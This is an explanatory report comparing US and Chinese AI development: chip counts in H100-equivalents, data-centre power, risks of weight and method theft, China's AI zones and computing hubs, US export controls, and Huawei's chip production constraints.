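# US–China AI competition: development zones, talent and hardened data centres

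## What is being compared: chips, power, people and secrets

The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Chinese central and local governments steer much of the work into development zones, where they offer chosen industries land, power, funding and premises, and into eight regions, called computing hubs, that Beijing has designated for large data centres. American companies build their own data centres, and the largest now draw about a gigawatt of electricity each. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls to limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

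It is easy to confuse the quantities that determine which arrangement produces better AI sooner and which keeps it more secret. For example, a country can have plenty of electricity but few chips, and a company that owns many chips may rent them to a competitor. The word "concentrated", often used in discussions of Chinese AI, also has at least three largely unrelated meanings.

### Why frontier AI takes so many chips

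A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model gets good at predicting text and, later, at carrying out tasks. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but training requires a huge number of calculations. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide for the research group Epoch AI, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, the job would take about 400 million years.

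AI chips are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a rated peak of nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A single H100 running at its rated peak would need some 8,000 years to perform them. A hundred thousand H100s, roughly the computing capacity that Epoch attributes to the Grok 4 run, would need a month at that speed. In practice they would need longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main stage of training achieves between 15 and 35% of a chip's rated speed, which would lengthen the run to roughly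 three to six months.

The chips also have to exchange results constantly while they train, so operators pack them close together. One standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train a frontier model has been growing about fivefold a year.

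Running a trained model to answer users, called inference, also takes computing. Ostrovsky puts a typical chatbot reply at about 100 trillion calculations, so a trillion replies equal one training run of 10^26 calculations. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, who would reach that total with about a thousand replies each. Inference is easier than training to spread across distant locations, because one user's reply does not depend on another's and distance adds little delay. A signal from Texas to Tokyo takes about 50 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer.

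Outsiders tend to forget that AI developers also use chips for experiments. Before the final training run of a model it releases, a developer tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final runs of released models. They found that the share was also low at two far smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market listings required them to disclose their spending: 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. These are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations.

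Final training runs account for an even smaller share of computing when inference is included. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development and inference. If final training runs took the same share of research and development computing as in 2024, they used only about a twentieth of the company's total. A shortage of chips therefore limits the number of ideas a laboratory can test and the number of customers it can serve, as well as the size of its largest model, and managers have to choose which of the three to cut back.

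### Counting chips that are not alike

One model of chip can do several times the work of another, so the usual unit of comparison is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100, rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers (a compact format now common in AI) by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips.

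ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Nvidia's B200, a later chip than the H100, is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data assumes that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, performs 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second. At the bottom of that range, one 910C is worth 0.76 H100-equivalents, and Epoch's totals for 2025 (600,000 chips, 460,000 H100-equivalents) imply about 0.77. A buyer would therefore need more than three 910Cs to match one B200.

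This comparison relies on specifications, which can mislead. Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure for the 910C, so Epoch assumes it is about double the 16-bit one. ChinaTalk adds that outsiders do not know how well Huawei's chips and software live up to their ratings. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the export controls of the time. It counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for inference because it moves data to and from memory so quickly. The H100-equivalent is a fair guide to training capacity but a poorer guide to how many users a country's chips can serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

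### What a gigawatt means

A data centre's power can be measured in two ways, and confusing them causes an error of roughly 30%. IT power supplies the computing equipment, which includes AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and network gear. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical supply. It is typically around 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database sizes many sites by the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. To convert IT power to total facility power, it multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. At the typical ratio, a site with one gigawatt of total facility power has about 770 megawatts for its computing equipment, and the AI chips get less than half of the site's total power.

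Both figures are for capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance.

An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady draw of 1.2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would supply some 830,000 households. Epoch rounds this up to a million. Seattle uses about one gigawatt on average. Most countries could manage a few sites of this size, but not a few dozen. Epoch calculates that 30 gigawatts, the upper end of what it expected American AI data centres to need by late 2027, would be about 5% of US power generation, 2.5% of China's and around 90% of Britain's.

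Power is a poor measure of computing capacity when two countries use different chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is roughly 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 900 per megawatt (more if OpenAI's figure includes power for cooling). By these figures, a gigawatt of Huawei's Ascend chips provides about half as much computing as a gigawatt of the chips OpenAI rents, so comparing the two countries by gigawatts alone would overstate China's relative computing capacity.

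### What a rival could steal

A developer that is behind can buy chips and hire people. It can also steal, and there are two quite different things to take.

There are two kinds of secrets. The first is the model weights, the file that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the experiments or the training run, provided they have enough chips. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves only the method to steal. The second kind is algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train better models with the same computing capacity, such as which mixture of training data works, which settings keep a large run stable, and which promising ideas failed.

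Because weights are a file, their owner can keep few copies, hold them on guarded machines and monitor what leaves. This is hard, since a company that sells access to a model has to load the weights onto a great many chips, but the defender at least knows what to guard. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND set out five levels of security for weights, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

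Secrets have no such boundary. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the earlier framework, locates them in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories, and identifies 44 ways of attacking them. Some secrets could be learned from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Guarding a server doesn't stop a researcher who changes jobs from remembering last month's results. To protect secrets, an employer has to limit who learns what, vet the people who learn it, and perhaps restrict where they go. These measures slow research in a way that locking a file does not, because researchers make progress largely by telling one another what they have found.

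A rival that steals a model's weights gets one model, which soon becomes outdated, while stolen methods help with every model it trains afterwards. Methods should be worth most to a developer that is short of chips. Denain and Wu argue that if most spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that already knows could get the same result for a fraction of the cost. If so, they expect companies that follow the leaders to need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of their computing to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not, because its share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it cannot settle the question.

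Developers can also catch up without this sort of theft. Ideas spread through publications and rumour, and a developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. This requires neither the stronger model's weights nor a source inside the company that made it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way.

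### Three meanings of "concentration"

A country's AI effort can be called concentrated when many of its chips are at one site. Training is simplest when all the chips are close together, and a single site is easier to guard, but it is also easier to find or hit. Horinger is concentrated in this sense, on a modest scale.

They might instead mean that many chips are under one controller, wherever the chips are. The leading example is Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that five American companies together held over 70%. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. One controller can even train models across several sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes how the company has linked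 data centres in those two places directly to each other so that they can train models together.

Ownership of chips is only a rough guide to who controls them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A government that can give orders to chip owners also has a form of control that ownership tables don't show.

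The speaker might also mean the people. Researchers can work in one place, such as a city or campus. They can also live hundreds of kilometres apart but be under the authority of one employer or state, which decides whom they work for and whether they may travel. In either case, the chips can be elsewhere, since researchers can run experiments on distant machines over a network.

Two imaginary countries show how far these can come apart:

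Country A puts all its chips on one desert campus and rents them to twenty rival firms, whose researchers live in six different cities.

Country B scatters its chips over twenty campuses, but one ministry commands them all and houses its researchers in a single guarded compound.

Country A has the single site of a centralised national project but none of its other features, while Country B has all the other features but no single site. Evidence of one kind of concentration is therefore weak evidence of the others. For example, if a government stops its leading AI researchers from going abroad, that shows it has authority over people, but not where the chips are or whether the researchers' employers share any results with one another.

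## 2017–2024: China builds AI zones and computing hubs

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for Chinese AI to keep up with the world's best by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set a target for the size of the core AI industry for each date, rising from 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in 2020 to a trillion yuan in 2030.

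The plan is vaguer about who should do the work. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists "Market-Dominant" as a basic principle, under which companies choose the technology while government plans, supports and regulates. Another is to use the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings. The State Council told officials to build AI industrial parks on China's existing high-tech zones.

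MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, reads the 2030 goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and other local officials that they would be rewarded for promoting AI. Local governments had money to spend on it. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, provincial and local governments accounted for 59% of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48% in 2007–2011.

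### How a development zone works

A development zone is a district with its own administration, usually a management committee that the city or provincial government appoints. The committee can lease land, approve projects and pay subsidies, so a company negotiates with one office instead of several city departments. The State Council grants some zones "national" status, but local officials run them day to day.

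Companies that move in can expect subsidies, lower rents, tax breaks and help with housing, according to The Strategist's article on China's data centres, *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Since 2023 many local governments have also issued computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing. Some support depends on moving, as in a contest that Anhui province co-hosted in the city of Wuhu in December 2023. More than 300 teams entered, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to Anhui, according to Johnson (2025) in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation.

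Cheng (2025) found that local officials mostly use financial support, rather than commands, to get AI firms to pursue the central government's objectives. Companies that dislike the terms in one city can try another.

Cities and provinces competed for the same engineers, investors and firms. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, found that they offered similar tax, rent and subsidy deals, and that at least eight of them held big AI conferences in 2018 in the hope of attracting the same famous entrepreneurs. Eleven provincial governments set goals for their core AI industries in 2020 that added up to 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target. Shanghai's and Sichuan's goals alone were enough to meet it. This suggests that the provinces coordinated little and were not dividing up a national quota set by Beijing. One estimate that Zeng cites put the industry's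 actual size in 2019 at 57 billion yuan.

Central ministries competed too. The Ministry of Science and Technology invited cities to apply to become AI "innovation and development pilot zones". Under its rules, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applicants already needed strong universities, national laboratories and leading technology companies. The ministry wanted about 20 zones by 2023, and Xinhua (2021) reported that it had 17 by December 2021. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ran its own "innovation and application" pilot zones, of which Xinhua counted eight in February 2021. Beijing, Shanghai and several other cities appear in both schemes. A Chinese "AI zone" may therefore be a title that a ministry has given to a whole city rather than a specific site or building.

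### Wuhan and Beijing

In May 2021, Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone, also known as Optics Valley, announced a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform with Huawei and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, on technology that China controls. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the zone's AI computing centre opened the same month. The centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other media that the institute and Huawei developed with a new local laboratory, Wuhan AI Research. By September 2024 it reportedly served 300 companies. A supercomputing centre opened next door in November 2022 for work in areas such as aerospace, gene sequencing and national defence.

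The centre is small by frontier standards. It started with 100 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second) and reached 400 in September 2024. Chinese AI centres usually quote 16-bit operations, of which an H100 can do about one petaflop, so 400 petaflops is roughly equivalent to 400 H100s. Even at their rated peak, 400 H100s would have taken about 20 years to complete the Grok 4 training run. The centre could support a research institute and a few hundred business customers, but could not have trained a 2024 frontier model in a reasonable time.

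Beijing's city government had been backing its own research institutes. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* examines an early one, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and its Zhiyuan Plan, which funded selected researchers. It treats the plan as typical of how the central government sets a direction and leaves ministries and localities to work out what to do. In 2020 the city helped set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with support from the science and education ministries and Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its founding director, Zhu Songchun, had been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles.

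BIGAI is pursuing AGI in an unusual way. Zhu favours "embodied" systems, which learn by acting in a real or simulated environment, and promises "small data, big tasks". In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in East Lake with Zhu as chief scientist. Its main project is a simulator of a whole society, meant to predict how people will respond to policies and help officials govern cities. Hannas and colleagues regard Wuhan as the test site for research done mostly in Beijing, and expect the central government to extend the system to other cities if it works.

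Both cases involve substantial state funding and an explicit aim to build AGI. Beijing's 2023 measures covered shared computing, open training data and research on large models, and Johnson calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Still, the people and machines are in different cities, overseen by a national academy, a private company, a university and two municipal governments. Johnson says DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the first Chinese model that many people saw as a credible frontier breakthrough. Its developer belonged to neither group and grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

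### Eastern Data, Western Compute

The central government also chose locations for data centres. Planners at the National Development and Reform Commission first wrote about "Eastern Data, Western Compute" in March 2020 and launched it in February 2022, with eight computing hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. China's State Council presented the project, which moves data across the country, as a successor to three earlier ones that move water, gas and electricity.

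The economic case for building in the west was that land and electricity cost less there than in the crowded east, where most users live. The west also has space, cool air that cuts cooling costs, and more wind and solar power than it can use. The Strategist gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for some solar projects in the west, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains that planners wanted the west to take work that could wait, such as storing backups and analysing data offline, and the east to keep work that needed an instant response.

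The programme's name is slightly misleading, however. China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* lists three eastern hubs and five western ones, but one of the western hubs surrounds Chengdu and Chongqing, two of China's largest cities, so half of the eight hubs are in regions where many users live. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence think tank, compiles the capacity each hub had reported by 2024. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

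| Hub | Clusters | Reported capacity (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | no total |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | 50.6 |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 18 |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 |

These figures are suspect because they add up to 278 exaflops, more than the 268 that officials gave for every data centre in China in September 2024, even though the table leaves out the whole Yangtze River Delta. The most likely reason is that local governments count different things. The national total is in 32-bit operations, while Ningxia's is in 16-bit operations, and an AI chip can do many more 16-bit operations each second. Claims about individual cities also conflict. Wuhan's local press expected the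 city to have China's highest concentration of computing with 30 exaflops in 2025, but Qingyang claimed to have passed that figure in 2024.

State-owned telephone companies made much of the investment. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom each put money into several clusters, as did Huawei. Alibaba invested in Zhangjiakou and Tencent in Guizhou and Ningxia. Several state banks built in Horinger, and Amazon's cloud business had a site in Ningxia. By June 2024, direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion). Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said this had brought total spending to more than 200 billion yuan. In 2022, a planning official had told China Daily to expect 400 billion yuan a year (*Western regions to gain computing power*).

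Little of the early construction was for AI. In 2023 China had 633 large and very large data centres, 14 national supercomputing centres and only 60 "intelligent computing centres", the Chinese term for sites with AI chips. Planners had designed the programme before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A 2021 government plan set targets for total computing capacity, the share of racks in use, energy efficiency and network delay, all of which a local government could meet with ordinary servers.

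### Empty racks and mismatched chips

ChatGPT set off a second, much less orderly wave of building. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Based on procurement documents, Reuters found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025).

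A project manager told Reuters that investors and local officials built without studying the market because they expected government bodies and state firms to become customers. Some also turned to data centres to escape the property slump, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. Data centres were also built outside the hubs Beijing had chosen. Shaanxi, which has cheap electricity but no hub, built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks, hoping Beijing would choose it later.

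Then the customers failed to appear. Local governments and companies cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, against 11 in all of 2023. Estimates of how much capacity stood idle vary enormously:

- Liu said in August 2024 that 63% of racks were in use, TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs* reported.
- A Beijing industry association found 34–41% of racks in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, according to Hanso.
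- Four of Reuters' sources put use at around 20–30%.
- Chinese news outlets wrote that up to 80% of new computing resources were unused, a figure that AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) takes from an MIT Technology Review investigation.
- A state research centre found that processors in privately held servers were busy less than 5% of the time, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024).

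Most of these figures could be true at once. A national average includes busy eastern sites, and a rack counts as occupied when a customer rents it to store old files. Many western centres ended up being used for storage, and Chinese analysts joked about "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Processor use matters more for AI than rack occupancy, but the 5% figure is for ordinary processors, and nobody seems to have published a reliable national rate for AI chips.

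Distance explains less than commentators often claim. Chatbots reply so slowly that a user would hardly notice a network delay several times the programme's 20-millisecond target, and training is even less sensitive to distance from users. The Strategist argues that remote centres can't run AI models for eastern users because answers would arrive too late, but this is true of financial trading rather than chatbots.

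Network prices are a better explanation. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit a second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three quarters of the total cost of a job. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou before it goes east. Even so, a developer could send 50 terabytes of training text over such a line in under five days, a small delay for a training run that lasts months.

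These centres were poor places to train a large model mainly because of their equipment. A large training run needs thousands of matching chips, because the slowest ones hold up the rest. Local governments had built many separate sites at different times and with different budgets. Some had only ordinary processors and could not run jobs written for AI chips. Others mixed Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, which need different software. A developer can't easily combine a hundred centres with a few hundred chips each for one training run, even if together they add a lot to the national total.

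DeepSeek then reduced the demand for training. Of the 144 companies that registered language models with the authorities in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training in 2025, according to a Chinese business newspaper that Sixth Tone cites. Most of the others adapted existing models, often DeepSeek's. Hanso credits the hubs with helping DeepSeek train its models, but the supporting evidence is a Wuhu government notice about running the model there, dated February 2025, after R1 had come out.

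### Central direction or local bidding?

Johnson sees these efforts as a "single, state-directed project". On this account, Xi Jinping set the direction in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, provinces tested ways to carry it out, and by August 2025 the State Council had written goals close to AGI into its plans for the whole economy. On this view, the contests in Anhui and the institutes in Beijing are local parts of a national plan in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products.

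Zeng had argued nearly the opposite in 2020. Fourteen provinces had issued 20 AI plans before 2017, so the State Council was adopting local projects rather than ordering new ones. After 2017, some provinces relabelled existing work to attract central money. Two later writers also stress the number of independent actors. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes "managed pluralism", in which the state provides energy, sites and favoured chips, and firms compete using these resources. Lin (2025), a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, contrasts AI's many scattered experiments with the concentrated teams that built China's high-speed railways and spacecraft. CGTN has some reason to play down central control, but the contrast fits the Wuhan and Beijing cases well.

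The best data on the general question come from *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025), which traced 115,679 Chinese policies of all kinds from 2004 to 2020. Local governments had originated 82% of the policies they carried out, but the share that came from the top had grown by 40% since 2013. Promotion had also come to depend on carrying out Beijing's policies rather than inventing new ones. This weakens Zeng's case for the years after 2017, since a province that relabels its plans to please the centre is responding to central power. It also helps explain the glut of data centres, because Beijing had in effect told every ambitious official in the country to back them, and the paper found that industrial policies from the top tend to suit local conditions less well.

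Johnson relies mainly on speeches and policy documents, which are good evidence of what leaders want but weaker evidence of control. If Beijing had been directing the construction, it would not have needed the nationwide assessment that its planners began in early 2025, after the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Xi also would not have had to ask officials, as The Strategist reports, whether every province really needed to go into AI and computing power. Beijing could make AI fashionable and say where the hubs should be, but it did not decide how many centres local governments built or which chips they bought.

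Planners were better at stopping projects. During the 2025 assessment they tightened the review of new projects and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. They also prepared to require a minimum rate of use and a signed customer before approving a centre. Officials in Zhongwei began paying builders only after clients had installed their equipment.

Beijing also wants some control over how existing machines are used. In June 2025 Chen Yili, an engineer at a think tank under the industry ministry, described plans for a state-run cloud that would rent out spare capacity from data centres across the country, with standard connections between public sites by 2028. "Everything will be handed over to our cloud," Chen told a conference. If it works, central officials will be able to assign computing jobs to machines that local governments paid for, which neither the 2017 plan nor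 the hubs allowed. They will still have to get Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to work together.

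## 2022–2026: export controls and China's supply of AI chips

Chinese data centres ended up with mismatched chips partly because the US government kept changing which ones Nvidia could sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, has tightened the rules several times since October 2022 and loosened them more than once. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall with Huawei chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

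### What Nvidia could sell, and when

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of AI chips on two criteria, their speed at arithmetic and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly kept the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so the rule did not cover them. BIS restricted those too in October 2023, with much stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, and its American competitor AMD made a similar chip, the MI308X. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's sales data to estimate what Chinese customers bought under each version of the rules:

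| Period | Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The first controls did little to limit supply. Chinese buyers got nearly twice as much computing power from one year of H800 sales alone as from two years of A100 sales. The 2023 rules limited supply more, at least for training, since buyers needed about 1.5 million H20s to match the computing power of 224,000 H100s.

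US policy changed direction repeatedly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration also halted H20 sales in April, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a long-term trend towards tighter controls, but "in fits and starts".

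Late in 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which matches the H100 at arithmetic, so one H200 does the work of six or seven H20s. The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licence records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes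 have links to the Chinese military. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products in its third quarter. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number approved.

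Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In early December 2026, US rules still barred Nvidia from selling newer chips, such as the B200, to China. They allowed licensed sales of the H200, but Nvidia was not selling it there.

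### Why China cannot simply make more chips

An AI chip does its arithmetic on the logic die, a piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors. Factories print these transistors with lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, instead uses an older type of machine and prints a single layer in several passes to draw finer lines. This slows production, raises costs and makes errors more likely.

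SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to a study of Huawei's plans that Epoch AI published in September 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million with the process it uses for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Epoch expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

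Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but it would have to discard a larger share of them, because a single flaw can ruin a die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch gives the example of a smartphone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies worked, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print, would work at the same density of flaws. Huawei instead shrank the two logic dies in the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. By the same arithmetic, this would raise the share that work from 18% to 35%. The 70% is an assumption, but the gain in working dies explains why Huawei would accept a smaller die.

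For now, however, Huawei's chip production is limited more by memory than by logic dies. A logic die can only work as fast as it receives data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies that data through thousands of tiny wires from stacks of memory dies beside the logic die. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The largest Chinese memory maker, CXMT, began 2026 with too little HBM to equip even a few hundred thousand of Huawei's chips.

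Huawei had got around both problems by using foreign parts. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also bought roughly 13 million stacks of HBM late that year, just before US controls on memory took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million chips. Epoch expects it to run out in 2026.

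Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, most of which rely on workarounds. Half are a version of the Ascend 950 that seems to use slower, more ordinary memory. Huawei sells it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, where arithmetic matters more than memory speed. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025. Only 240,000 chips have Chinese HBM, and the last 80,000 have smuggled HBM. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. The total is more reliable because it matches the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

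### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, roughly 25 times as many. Epoch's most favourable estimate for Huawei is 6% of Nvidia's output.

This comparison counts all of Huawei's memory, including stockpiled and smuggled HBM. To see what China could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch also modelled production with Chinese HBM alone. It started from estimates by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumed that Huawei gets 75% of this memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers claim more of it, and that a finished chip appears five months after work on its memory begins. The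 gap in total computing is the memory gap multiplied by the difference in how much computing each company gets from a gigabyte of memory:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing capacity per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing capacity produced | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

Even if China's memory makers close most of the gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would still produce just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, only about 1% of Nvidia's output. As Huawei's memory supply improves, the weakness of its chips limits it more.

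Some of these numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Epoch's assumptions about timing cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. The ninefold lead in 2028 depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in a chip it has not finished designing. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch used 256 gigabytes. Nvidia's lead also shrinks, from 71-fold to 32-fold, if one compares the speed of the memory, which matters more for inference. But even on Epoch's most favourable estimates for Huawei, Nvidia is more than 20 times ahead if Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

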